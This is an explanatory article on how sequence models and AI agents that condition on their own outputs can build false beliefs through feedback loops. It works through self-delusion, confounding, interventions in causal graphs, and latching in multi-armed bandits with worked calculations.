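# Feedback loops between a sequence model's outputs and its later inputs

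## What happens when a model reads its own output?

A sequence model is a computer program that gives probabilities for the next item in a sequence, given the items before it. The items can be words, the movements of a robot arm or the readings of a sensor. The best-known sequence models are the large language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Engineers first train these models to predict text that people wrote. When a model is then used to write new text, its own output makes up a growing share of its input. This feedback loop is necessary for coherent writing, but it also means that one wrong guess can lead to others.

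### From prediction to generation

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a model predicts the next word after "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the phrase and runs the model again on the longer text. Now "the" has a probability of 0.77, more than twice what it had a step earlier. The program repeats this process until the text ends.

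The program has to add each word it picks to the model's input because the model has no other record of the choice. Without that step, the model would choose the second word as if there had been no first word, and might well write the same word twice. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model will probably begin with "Charles", and having "Charles" in the text makes "Darwin" the likely next word.

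The context is everything the model reads when it makes its next prediction, including its own earlier output. While the model writes, only the context changes, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed. The basic procedure treats every word in the context the same way, whether a person typed it or the program picked it. Chat systems label the user's words and the assistant's, but researchers have to measure how much a model uses those labels.

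A chat assistant applies this procedure to a whole conversation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. An agent here is a language model together with a program that carries out the commands the model writes. Each time the user sends a message, the model receives the conversation so far, including its own replies and commands. If the model writes a command, such as one that displays a file, Codex runs it, appends the result to the context and runs the model again. One request can involve hundreds of these rounds. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with something shorter. In an early version, the model wrote a summary and continued from it, so the summary was the model's only record of what the user had said and what the files had contained.

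Many robots have no such loop in their context, because the model that steers them receives only the current camera image. That is not enough for a long job such as washing dishes, where the robot needs a record of whether it has already added soap. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot a written memory for this purpose. At each step, the model reads its last note and updates it, for instance to record that the robot has picked up a bowl. *ActMem-VLA* (2026) describes a more literal version, in which the model receives a compressed record of the robot's past movements.

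### Actions, observations and hidden facts

An action is an item the model produced, and an observation is an item that came from outside it. When an assistant writes a command to open a file, the command is an action and the file's contents are an observation. A policy is a rule that gives probabilities for the next action given what came before. "Brake if the light is red" is a very simple policy. A sequence model trained on recordings of a driver becomes a policy once its predictions control the pedals.

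Training data seldom records everything known by the people who produced it. A hidden variable is a fact that influenced the training data but that the model cannot see. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stock trader who knows from a private source whether a price is about to rise. The records show the trades and the profits but not the source. A model can still learn a good deal about what the trader knew by conditioning, which means updating beliefs by treating an item as evidence of whatever usually causes it. Anyone who sees this trader buy should expect the price to rise, because the trader's knowledge caused the purchase.

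How a model handles its own output also depends on whose sequences it learned from. Off-policy training uses sequences that others produced, and on-policy training uses sequences that the model produced. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy training to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into, and on-policy training to playing one's own games. A language model's first and largest round of training is off-policy, on text that mostly came from people. Its own output, which has its own kinds of mistakes, is therefore partly unfamiliar to it. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

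For comparison, Torne and colleagues replaced the written summary in their robot's input with a plain log of every instruction the model had issued. In the human demonstrations used for training, an instruction such as "pick up bowl" usually occurred once, because people seldom failed to pick up the bowl. The robot sometimes failed and issued the instruction again, so the log filled up with repetitions that were rare in training. The model did significantly worse with the log than with the summaries, which left out failed attempts. They ran ten trials per task, and the explanation is their own interpretation, but the result shows that an accurate record of a model's own actions can be a worse input than an edited one.

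### The cheeseburger conversation

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, opens with an imagined conversation between a customer and a fast-food restaurant's AI. The customer asks what is on the menu, and the AI says cheeseburgers. The customer says the menu has tacos instead, and the AI agrees. When the customer asks again, the AI says cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it a second time and it agrees, but when asked a third time, it still says cheeseburgers.

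The model's first answer, cheeseburgers, is an ordinary mistake. The menu is a hidden variable, so the model has to guess, and cheeseburgers are a reasonable guess. Ortega and colleagues focus on what happens next. The guess enters the context, and the model conditions on it as it would on any other sentence. In text that people wrote, someone behind a counter who says there are cheeseburgers has usually seen the menu, so the statement is good evidence of what's on it. But the model sampled its answer at random, so that answer provides no evidence about the menu. They call a false belief that arises this way self-delusion.

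A distortion is self-reinforcing if the first error raises the chance of the second, which an ordinary mistake does not do. The cheeseburger transcript could show either, because a model with a fixed preference for cheeseburgers would have produced the same lines without being influenced by its earlier answers. By the third question, the context contains four statements for tacos and two for cheeseburgers. If there is a feedback loop, the model must therefore be giving extra weight to its own first answers or continuing a pattern in which this question gets this reply.

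One can tell the cases apart by removing the model's earlier answer from the context, asking again and comparing the probabilities. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind with small language models that use software tools. The models produced the exact command that had just failed in 19% of cases when the failure was in the context, and in none before it was there.

A model's own output can create a feedback loop without a second speaker. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that is answering a question about a research paper and, lacking the author's name, guesses "Maxwell". The context now names Maxwell as the author, and the rest of the answer builds on that.

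### Three routes back to the input

In the Maxwell example, the output returns directly through the context, so it affects the next word without anything having to happen outside the model.

Output can also return through tools, people or other models. If the user copies the answer about Maxwell onto a web page, the assistant might find that page a week later when it searches for the paper's author. The name then arrives as an observation, although it began as the model's own guess. Labels that separate the user's words from the assistant's don't help here, because the sentence did come from outside. Programming agents regularly encounter their own output this way. Bolin points out that the main output of such an agent is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine. When the agent later opens one of those files, it reads its own work as a tool result.

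With people in the loop, the output may change what the model is trying to predict. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) give the example of a news recommender whose choice of articles shifts a reader's opinions. The reader's later clicks reflect opinions the recommender helped form.

The third route is through later training data. If a company trains its next model on text that includes the web page about Maxwell, that model can learn the guess. Ortega and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model generates a great deal of text, the text is added to the training data, and training on it only confirms the model's biases. Even output that contains nothing false can have this effect, because it can determine which data will exist. Pagan and colleagues note that a hiring program learns about the skills only of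 people it hired, and that a policing program registers crime only in the neighbourhoods where it sent patrols. This route is usually the slowest, and it is the only one that alters the model's weights, so an error can reach people who had no part in the original conversation.

### Amplifying and damping

Whether a returning error matters depends on what happens to it at each pass. Take an error of size 1 and multiply it at every pass, first by 1.2 and then by 0.8:

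- × 1.2: 1.20, 1.44, 1.73, 2.07, 2.49, and 6.19 after ten passes
- × 0.8: 0.80, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41, 0.33, and 0.11 after ten passes

The upper loop amplifies the error and the lower one damps it. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, but Pagan and colleagues warn that other writers use those terms for good and bad outcomes. No one sets a language model's multiplier directly. It depends on how strongly an earlier error affects the next output and how much new information counteracts that effect.

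A simulation by Pagan and colleagues shows both kinds of loop in one recommender system. In one version, each recommendation moved a user's interest slightly towards the recommended content. Users who began with an interest above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, drifted upwards and the others drifted downwards, so a moderate difference between two groups of users became extreme. In another version, the recommendations did not change users' interests. The system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2, but the clicks kept supplying accurate information, and after 50,000 steps the bias had almost disappeared. The clicks could correct the estimate because, unlike in the first version, the system was not changing the interests it measured.

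A model's own output can help damp a feedback loop. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) discusses a language model that made a statement and soon afterwards called it wrong, which it could do because the statement had become part of its input. People can also damp a loop. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that influence events, uses the term "self-negating" for loops in which people respond to a prediction by preventing the outcome. For example, drivers might respond to a forecast of a traffic jam by taking other roads, which prevents the jam.

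The multiplier is a simplification that misleads in two ways. First, real errors do not grow for ever. A probability cannot exceed 1, so an amplifying loop in a language model may end in a steady, confident wrong answer. Second, correction can cause problems if it is too strong or comes too late. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) gives the limits for an idealised corrector, where a strength of 1 removes the whole error in one step. If the corrector acts on the current error, any strength between 0 and 2 eventually brings the error towards zero. A strength of 1.5 overshoots, but the error still shrinks, from 1 to −0.5 and then 0.25. If the corrector acts on information five steps old, the strength must stay below about 0.285, or the corrections themselves make the error persist.

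A loop that settles is not necessarily getting closer to the truth. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) repeatedly gave a language model its own last output with the same instruction. When the instruction was to paraphrase, the texts grew more alike and settled around one meaning. When it was to negate, the texts drifted and never settled. The instruction can therefore determine how a loop behaves even when the model stays the same. But faithful paraphrases of a false sentence are also false, and Tacheny measured only how similar the texts were to one another, not whether they were true.

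## Why can a perfect predictor of an expert fail when it acts in the expert's place?

In the cheeseburger conversation, a model treated its own guess as if it came from someone who had read the menu. Even a model that predicts an expert perfectly can make this mistake, so better training won't necessarily fix it. Ortega and colleagues show this with a game with two boxes, in which the model's predictions are right while the expert plays but go wrong when the model plays instead.

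### The prize and the frog

A prize is equally likely to be in box 1 or box 2, and the other box contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens that box. The model learns from records of many such games, which show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. About half of the records therefore read "box 1, prize" and the rest "box 2, prize".

Let the hidden variable θ be the prize's location, and let a be the box that someone opens. Then P(a | θ) is the probability of opening box a given that the prize is at θ.

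Suppose first that the model only watches. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of ½. Then the expert opens box 1, and the model updates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. The rule multiplies the starting probability of each location by the probability that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were there, and then divides by the total:

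- Prize in box 1: ½ × 1 = ½
- Prize in box 2: ½ × 0 = 0
- P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = ½ / (½ + 0) = 1

It follows that P(prize | a = 1) = 1. The model predicts a prize with certainty before the box is opened, and the prediction is always correct because the expert opens box 1 only when it contains a prize.

When the model takes the expert's place, nobody tells it where the prize is, so it samples from its own prediction, choosing each box with equal probability. If it picks box 1, the context then contains "box 1", just as it would if the expert had chosen, and the same calculation makes the model certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. But it will find a frog in half of its games.

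The choice itself was fine, since nobody without the expert's knowledge can find the prize more than half the time. The mistake is becoming certain after choosing. That certainty does no harm in this game, because the game is over, but elsewhere the next decision may depend on it. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, describe drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice they cannot see. A self-driving car that learned from these drivers but does not receive the forecast could take its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice, which would give it a reason to keep going fast.

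### Seeing an action and setting it

To get the right answer for the model's own choice, one has to change one number in the calculation. The expert's probability of opening box 1 was 1 or 0, depending on where the prize was. The coin's probability of picking box 1 is ½ in either case:

- Prize in box 1: ½ × ½ = ¼
- Prize in box 2: ½ × ½ = ¼
- P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = ¼ / (¼ + ¼) = ½

The term that changed, P(a | θ), now has the same value for both locations, so it cancels. The model can still predict what it would find in each arrangement, so it can average over the two. The chance of a prize is P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½, which is correct.

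The notation do(a) marks a as an intervention, meaning that it is treated as set from outside its usual causes. It is then evidence about its effects but not about its causes. If the model opens box 1 and sees a frog, it can conclude that the prize is in box 2, but the act of opening box 1 is not itself evidence about where the prize is. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) reaches the same correction for a learner with a long history of actions. If the learner knows that the expert did not choose those actions, it leaves the expert's probabilities for them out of its update.

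The mistake is larger when the model has learned from a better-informed expert. If the expert is right in only nine games out of ten, conditioning on the model's own choice gives a 0.9 probability of a prize, while the true probability is still ½. If the expert is guessing, both probabilities are ½ and there is no self-delusion.

Researchers draw such situations as causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. In the expert's game, an arrow runs from the prize's location to the expert's choice, because the expert knows the location and acts on it. Arrows also run from both the location and the choice to the contents of the opened box. The location is a confounder, a hidden variable that influences both an action and what follows it. *Scrutinizing the foundations*, Esanu's philosophical response to Ortega and colleagues, gives the example of children's height and reading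 ability. Taller children read better because they are older, so height predicts reading without causing it.

In a causal graph, intervening on an action removes the arrows into it and leaves the others in place. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. An observer who sees that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, and therefore about recent rainfall. Someone who turns it on for ten minutes wets the pavement just as much but learns nothing about the season or the rain.

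Engineers who design control systems rarely run into this problem. As Ortega and colleagues point out, they treat the controller's actions as settings that come from outside the probability model, so they use the correct formula without having to think about it. A sequence model predicts both actions and observations, which makes it possible to confuse the two. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the senses, which may guard against this confusion and may be why people cannot tickle themselves.

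### Why more data does not help

Another million records of the expert's games would all show a prize, so they would only strengthen the model's prediction that opening a box leads to a prize. That prediction is correct for the expert's games, but when the model itself chooses, the right probability is ½. A model that predicted ½ would do worse in training, so training on these records pushes the model away from the probability it will need.

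Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, prove a general version of this. They analyze how well the best possible predictor of recorded data predicts the results of an agent's own actions. If a confounder makes the agent's situation differ from the recorded one, the predictor has an extra error that more recorded data cannot in general remove. For the boxes, their formula gives an extra squared error of (1 − ½)² = ¼.

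Experiments with trained networks fit this argument. Vuorio and colleagues gave a network new expert records throughout training so that it could not run short of data. The network closely matched the ideal predictor of the expert but did much worse than the expert when it had to act. Douglas and colleagues trained a small network on a game with a lock that has 15 switches. Ten have the same correct setting in every game, and only the expert knows the correct settings of the other five. The network found the right combination about 16% of the time, but its predictions of whether the lock would open were far off. Their mismatch score was 1.39, where 0 would mean that the predictions matched reality.

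Unlike exposure bias, these failures occur even when everything in the context is familiar to the model. In the box game, for example, half of the model's training records contain "box 1". Ortega and colleagues note that exposure bias matters less as a model gets better at predicting the expert's actions, whereas confounding remains however good the model is.

### When conditioning gives the right answer

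The problem disappears if the model can see what the expert saw. If it knows that the prize is in box 1, its own choice gives it no further evidence about the location, so conditioning on that choice and intervening on it give the same prediction. Behaviour cloning means training a policy to predict an expert's recorded actions, with no practice of its own. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) proves that it works under this condition.

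The condition is easy to violate without noticing. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that learns to drive from drone footage of a motorway. The footage shows each car's position and speed but not its tail lights, which the drivers used to decide when to slow down. In a simplified numerical version, the human driver always scores 1, while a policy that reproduces the recorded behaviour exactly, given what the drone can see, scores 0.5 on average.

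The problem also becomes small if later observations reveal the hidden variable clearly enough. Suppose that the expert is right nine times out of ten, and that the model has opened box 1 but cannot yet see inside. It hears a croak that seems to come from box 1. The table gives the probability that the prize is in box 1, depending on how often such a croak comes from the box it seems to come from:

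| Reliability of the croak | Conditioning on the model's choice | Treating the choice as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

When the croak is unreliable, the model still assigns too high a probability to having chosen well. When the croak is reliable, both calculations give nearly the same answer. Vuorio and colleagues therefore expect the largest delusions where the expert behaves predictably and the world responds unpredictably, because the actions then carry most of the apparent information.

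Conditioning on the action is also correct if the action determines the hidden variable. Suppose both boxes start empty and a host secretly puts the prize into whichever box the player is about to open. The causal arrow then runs from the choice to the location. A model that opens box 1 at random can correctly predict a prize with certainty. Ortega and colleagues analyze this reversed graph and find that P(θ | do(a)) equals P(θ | a), so even an intervention fixes the location.

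*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar case, in which a chatbot playing twenty questions agrees to think of an object but never settles on one. Each answer it gives rules out some objects, and whatever it finally names has to fit the answers so far. If it has said that the object is alive, then the object is alive, because it had not already chosen an object that could make the answer wrong. In this game, the model should therefore treat its earlier answers as reliable.

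### What the records leave open

The expert's game and the host's game can produce identical records. In both, players open each box half the time and always find a prize. Adding the prize's location to the records would not distinguish the games, since it always matches the box the player opened. But a model that chooses at random will find a prize half the time in the expert's game and every time in the host's game.

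Therefore, no calculation from the joint distribution (the probabilities of every combination of location, choice and contents) can give the right answer for both games. We also need to know whether the location was settled before the choice or because of it. Kaddour and colleagues make the same point about the sprinkler. A graph in which slippery pavement causes rain can fit the data as well as the sensible one and is equally good for prediction. It gives wrong answers only about what would happen if someone changed something.

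Vuorio and colleagues prove a partial exception. Expert records can be enough if the hidden variable stays the same throughout each recording, and if each recording includes every action in every situation infinitely often. If an expert played forever with the same two boxes and sometimes opened the wrong one by accident, the recording would show what each box contains, and one could work out the effect of an action without relying on the expert's reasons for choosing it. But this assumes that opening a box never moves the prize, which is itself causal knowledge and is false in the host's game. Real recordings are also finite, and good experts seldom try every wrong action.

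### From boxes to words

Ortega and colleagues apply the argument to text with an example of four words. The user supplies the first, the model writes the second, the user supplies the third, and the model has to predict the fourth. The hidden variable θ now stands for whatever the people who wrote the training text knew and the model cannot see. If people had written all three words so far, the probability of each possible θ would be proportional to this product:

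P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The third factor describes how an informed writer's knowledge would have influenced the choice of x₂. Since the model wrote x₂ instead, that factor has to be removed. The word stays in the context for the last factor, because the user's next word may be a response to it. If the model writes "cheeseburgers" and the user replies "no", the "no" is informative about the menu only because it responds to "cheeseburgers".

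To predict the fourth word, we average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. Dropping the factor for x₂ gives P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃), while the target for a model trained only to predict people's text is P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃).

In the example from Douglas and colleagues, the model guesses the author of a paper. Suppose ten people are equally likely to have written it, and people who name its author in print are right 95% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the other nine names. The model picks "Maxwell" at random. The user then asks where the author worked, which gives no evidence about who the author is. If the model treats "Maxwell" as if an informed writer had supplied it, it gives him a 95% chance of being the author and will probably answer with Maxwell's university. If it treats the name as its own intervention, his chance is still 10%, and the best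 reply is that it does not know.

The argument assumes that a language model infers the hidden facts behind a text, although it is trained only to predict words. Andreas (2022) tested this assumption in *Language Models as Agent Models*, using an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both. Each of the 10,000 articles contained ten statements by a single author, whose type the article did not mention. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text, then examined its internal state halfway through articles it had not seen. From that state, Andreas could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy. When the network wrote its own articles, about a third were consistent with each type, as in the original encyclopedia.

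The network did not select an author type before it began an article. The first statements were random, and the later ones followed from them. Andreas gives a similar example in ordinary language. If a model happens to write that rutabagas are sentient, it should continue as someone who believes this would. Here the model should condition on its own words because they determine what kind of writer it is imitating, much as the player's choice determines the location in the host's game.

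But the same words can also make claims about the world, and those claims do not become true because the model wrote them. "Maxwell wrote this paper" makes the rest of the text more likely to come from a writer who believes that Maxwell wrote it, and in the training data such writers are usually right. To stay consistent without treating its own output as evidence about the world, a model would have to infer that the writer believes the claim without inferring that the claim is true. Ordinary next-word prediction does not train it to separate these inferences. This is a problem for any simple proposal to make a model ignore what it has already written.

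### What do writers know that a model does not?

According to Andreas, a language model never directly observes writers' beliefs, desires or intentions. It also doesn't observe the surroundings in which people speak. A waiter has looked at the menu and a witness was at the scene, but the text may contain only what they said.

Writers also leave out much of their reasoning. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, view a text as the compressed result of a longer process of thought. They had a language model add missing background knowledge and reasoning steps to mathematical web pages, then trained a smaller model on the expanded pages. The smaller model solved 25.4% of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 5.7% for a model trained on the original pages. Some of the improvement may have come from the larger model's knowledge. However, the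 smaller model also improved over several rounds of adding the missing material itself, so at least some of that material could be recovered from the text.

The argument is weaker for facts a model can recover than for facts that no text contains. A better model may be able to reconstruct a missing step in a proof, and it may already know who wrote a well-known paper. Douglas and colleagues are right that a larger model does not solve the problem as long as the fact stays hidden, but a larger model can reduce the number of hidden facts. It still cannot work out today's menu at a restaurant that has not published it. The problem should therefore persist most with private, local and recent facts, unless someone puts them into the context, for example by pasting in the menu.

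### Does it help to label the speaker?

In principle, a model could use the speaker labels in a chat to treat the user's lines as observations and its own as interventions. Whether it learns to do so depends on who wrote the assistant's lines in the training data.

A model is trained on real restaurant conversations in which every line is labelled "customer" or "waiter", and all of the waiters had seen the menu. When the model takes the waiter's part without seeing the menu, its guess appears under a label that has always marked an informed speaker. The label strengthens the model's false conclusion that the guess came from someone who had seen the menu, because an unlabelled line could have come from a customer who hadn't.

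The same can happen in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, often answers that people wrote for the assistant to imitate. The post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* observes that the person demonstrating a task may have information that the model lacks, in which case a model that copies them learns the wrong level of confidence. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested fine-tuning on facts that were new to the model. The model learned these examples slowly, and as it did, it gave more false answers to other questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's false answers resemble the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training examples. If those examples answer "I don't know", the model can learn to do the same. Both experiments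 concern the model's first guess and do not measure whether it then treats that guess as evidence.

A label would solve the problem only if the model learned that a word means something different when the model wrote it. Ortega and colleagues suggest thinking of a word and its intervened version as two separate symbols. With three positions and two possible words, there are 2³ = 8 histories if we ignore who wrote each word, and 4³ = 64 if we keep track. Records of informed people talking to each other contain only the first 8 histories.

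Modern assistants also train on their own answers. Esanu argues that training on human feedback reduces exposure bias but does not address the confounding. But Douglas and colleagues argue that training a model on its own output can remove the delusion, although they tested this only in simple games. Esanu objects that feedback methods were not designed to deal with confounding, yet they could still fix it. If a model sees enough cases in which it wrote "Maxwell" and the text that followed showed the name to be wrong, it can learn that its own use of a name is weak evidence that the name is right.

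## Does feedback from the world correct the false belief?

In most tasks, unlike in the box game, the model acts many times and can learn from the observation that follows each action. These observations usually correct a false belief eventually if the model treats its past actions as interventions, but if it conditions on those actions instead, it can become more confident in the belief with every failure.

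### A slot machine with five arms

Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-armed slot machine, a type of problem called a multi-armed bandit. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75, and each of the other four with probability 0.25. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model starts with all of these probabilities but no information about which arm is best, so it first assigns each arm a 0.20 probability of being the best.

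Suppose the model pulls arm 1 and wins nothing. If it conditions on the pull, it multiplies the starting probability of each arm by the probability that the expert would pull arm 1, and then by the probability that arm 1 would pay nothing:

- Arm 1 is best: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03
- Arm 2 is best: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015, and the same for arms 3, 4 and 5
- P(arm 1 is best) = 0.03 / (0.03 + 4 × 0.015) = 0.33

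The failure has raised the model's confidence in arm 1 from 0.20 to 0.33. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, it leaves out the expert's probabilities, and its confidence falls to 0.08:

- Arm 1 is best: 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05
- Arm 2 is best: 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and the same for arms 3, 4 and 5
- P(arm 1 is best) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 4 × 0.15) = 0.08

The higher number would be correct if the expert had pulled the arm. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when it is the best one, while a loss is only three times as likely from a bad arm as from the best one. On balance, a losing pull by the expert therefore doubles the odds of that arm against any other. A model that conditions on its own pulls applies the same doubling to its own losing streak:

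| Losses in a row on arm 1 | Conditioning on the pulls | Treating the pulls as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.001 |

After ten losses in a row, the model that conditions is 99.6% sure that it has found the best arm.

Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 pulls for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. When the model conditioned on its pulls, it settled on arm 3 in one run, arm 2 in another and arm 1 in the third. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms early on. It then chose arm 1 for at least eight of the last ten pulls in all three runs.

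Six short runs are only an illustration, but in the one that settled on arm 3, the model's own choices far outweighed the payouts. The model pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won five times, about as often as expected from a bad arm. The payouts alone give odds of about 20,000 to 1 that arm 1 is better than arm 3. But each pull of arm 3 also counts as an expert's recommendation, which multiplies the odds in favour of arm 3 by six. After nineteen pulls, the combined odds are about 31 billion to 1 in favour of arm 3.

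Researchers call this behaviour latching. The model repeats an earlier action because it treats having taken that action as evidence that it was right, and each repetition adds more of the same false evidence.

### The Bayesian control rule

The calculation that avoids latching is an example of the Bayesian control rule. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, derive it for any task in which a designer has a list of possible worlds and knows how an expert would act in each. The rule is to sample the next action from P(a | do(past actions), past observations). With θ for the hidden fact about which world is the real one, the probability of the next action is an average over the experts:

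P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁…aₜ), o₁…oₜ) = Σ P(aₜ₊₁ | θ, a₁…aₜ, o₁…oₜ) × P(θ | do(a₁…aₜ), o₁…oₜ)

The sum runs over all values of θ. After each new observation, the agent updates the weights of the experts:

P(θ | do(a₁…aₜ), o₁…oₜ) ∝ P(oₜ | θ, a₁…aₜ, o₁…oₜ₋₁) × P(θ | do(a₁…aₜ₋₁), o₁…oₜ₋₁)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. As in the four-word example, the update has no factor for how likely an expert would have been to choose aₜ, but the factor for the observation still includes aₜ.

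Ortega and Braun derive the control rule by finding the agent that deviates least, on average, from the right expert. They measure deviation by relative entropy, the average number of extra bits needed to record events with a code built for the wrong probabilities. If the calculation treats the agent's actions as ordinary data, the best agent conditions on them, but if it treats them as interventions, the control rule is the only solution. The proof of the control rule therefore assumes that actions are interventions.

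*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) describes a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses it to simulate more, to explain why a model's own outputs should not count as evidence. She would not add the simulated data to her evidence, because they only reflect what she already believed.

An easier way to follow the rule, without calculating the average, is for the agent to draw one value of θ at random according to its current beliefs and do what the expert for that value would do. After the single loss on arm 1, for example, it would draw arm 1 as the best arm with probability 0.08 and each of the other arms with probability 0.23. It would then pull the drawn arm 60% of the time, as the expert does. Each action has the same probability under both procedures. But the agent has to discard the drawn value after acting, because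 a random draw is no more informative about θ than the action that follows from it.

This procedure is Thompson sampling, which is much older than the control rule. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, trace it to a 1933 paper by Thompson on testing two drugs while giving as few patients as possible the worse one. If the evidence so far gives the first drug a 70% chance of being better, Thompson proposed giving it to 70% of the next patients. The other 30% get the second drug, in case its poor results so far were due to chance. Most later researchers treated this as a rule of thumb, but Ortega and Braun derive it from probability theory and the do notation.

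### How reliable must the feedback be?

The croak example showed that sufficiently reliable feedback can correct even a model that conditions on its own actions. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, by Swamy, Choudhury, Bagnell and Wu, examines the limits of this correction. It studies contextual decision processes, in which a hidden variable is set randomly at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the end. The variable can affect both the rewards and how the situation changes. ("Contextual" refers to this hidden variable, not to a model's input.) The expert knows the variable's value, while the learner sees only the situations and its own actions.

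Two formulas for the learner's belief differ in how they treat its past actions. The off-policy posterior conditions on those actions, as a learner trained only on the expert's recordings would. The on-policy posterior treats them as interventions, as the control rule does.

Swamy and colleagues then simulated both learners on five-armed machines for 2,000 steps, with 100 trials for each setting. They varied how often the expert chose the best arm and how often the feedback was correct. The on-policy learner came to match the expert except when the feedback was correct exactly half the time and so carried no information. The off-policy learner matched the expert in some settings and latched in others, with a boundary so sharp that a slight change in one of these rates could switch the outcome.

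One can work out where that boundary should lie. The following calculation is this reference's own and does not appear in the paper. Let p be the probability that the expert pulls the best arm, q the probability that the expert pulls any particular other arm, and f the probability that the feedback is correct. Suppose the off-policy learner has settled on a wrong arm, so that it pulls this arm with probability p and each other arm, including the best one, with probability q. Its log-odds are the logarithm of the probability it gives the wrong arm divided by the probability it gives the best arm. They change as follows:

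- With probability p, the learner pulls the wrong arm. The pull adds ln(p/q) to the log-odds, and the feedback subtracts (2f − 1) ln(f/(1 − f)) on average.
- With probability q, it pulls the best arm. The pull subtracts ln(p/q), and the feedback again subtracts (2f − 1) ln(f/(1 − f)) on average.
- If it pulls any other arm, nothing changes, since both hypotheses give that pull and its result the same probability.

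The average change per step is therefore:

(p − q) ln(p/q) − (p + q)(2f − 1) ln(f/(1 − f))

If the average change per step is positive, the false belief grows stronger, and if it is negative, the feedback weakens the belief. For informative feedback, the sign changes at f = p/(p + q), which is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, for the expert in the example. The example's feedback is correct only 75% of the time, so the average change is +0.51 per step, which multiplies the odds of the wrong arm by about 1.7.

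The fraction p/(p + q) has a simple meaning. Among the times when the expert pulls either the best arm or one particular other arm, it is the share in which the expert pulls the best one. Feedback can dislodge the false belief only if it is more reliable than the expert's choices were. A better expert therefore makes the learner harder to correct, as this table for five arms shows:

| How often the expert pulls the best arm | How often the feedback must be correct |
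|---|---|
| 80% | more than 94% |
| 60% | more than 86% |
| 40% | more than 73% |
| 20% | more than 50% |

In the last row the expert is guessing, so any informative feedback is enough to correct the false belief. If the expert never errs, no noisy feedback can correct a learner that imitates it.

The formula also explains why the boundary is so sharp. With the 60% expert, the log-odds of a settled false belief rise by about 0.11 per step if the feedback is correct 84% of the time and fall by about 0.09 if it is correct 87% of the time. Over 2,000 steps, either change is enough to determine whether the false belief persists.

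The simulations agree with this as far as they can be compared. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* plots one case over time, in which the expert is right 80% of the time and the feedback 70% of the time, far below the 94% limit in the table. The off-policy learner latched and chose the best arm in a fifth of the trials, no more often than chance, while the on-policy learner reached the expert's 80%. The paper also reports that the off-policy learner coped with noisier feedback when the expert made more mistakes. The learners sometimes played a different arm from the one they had chosen, which could change the limit. If this noise came on top of the randomness assumed above, the limit would fall from 94% to about 92% for the 80% expert, and from 86% to about 80% for the 60% expert.

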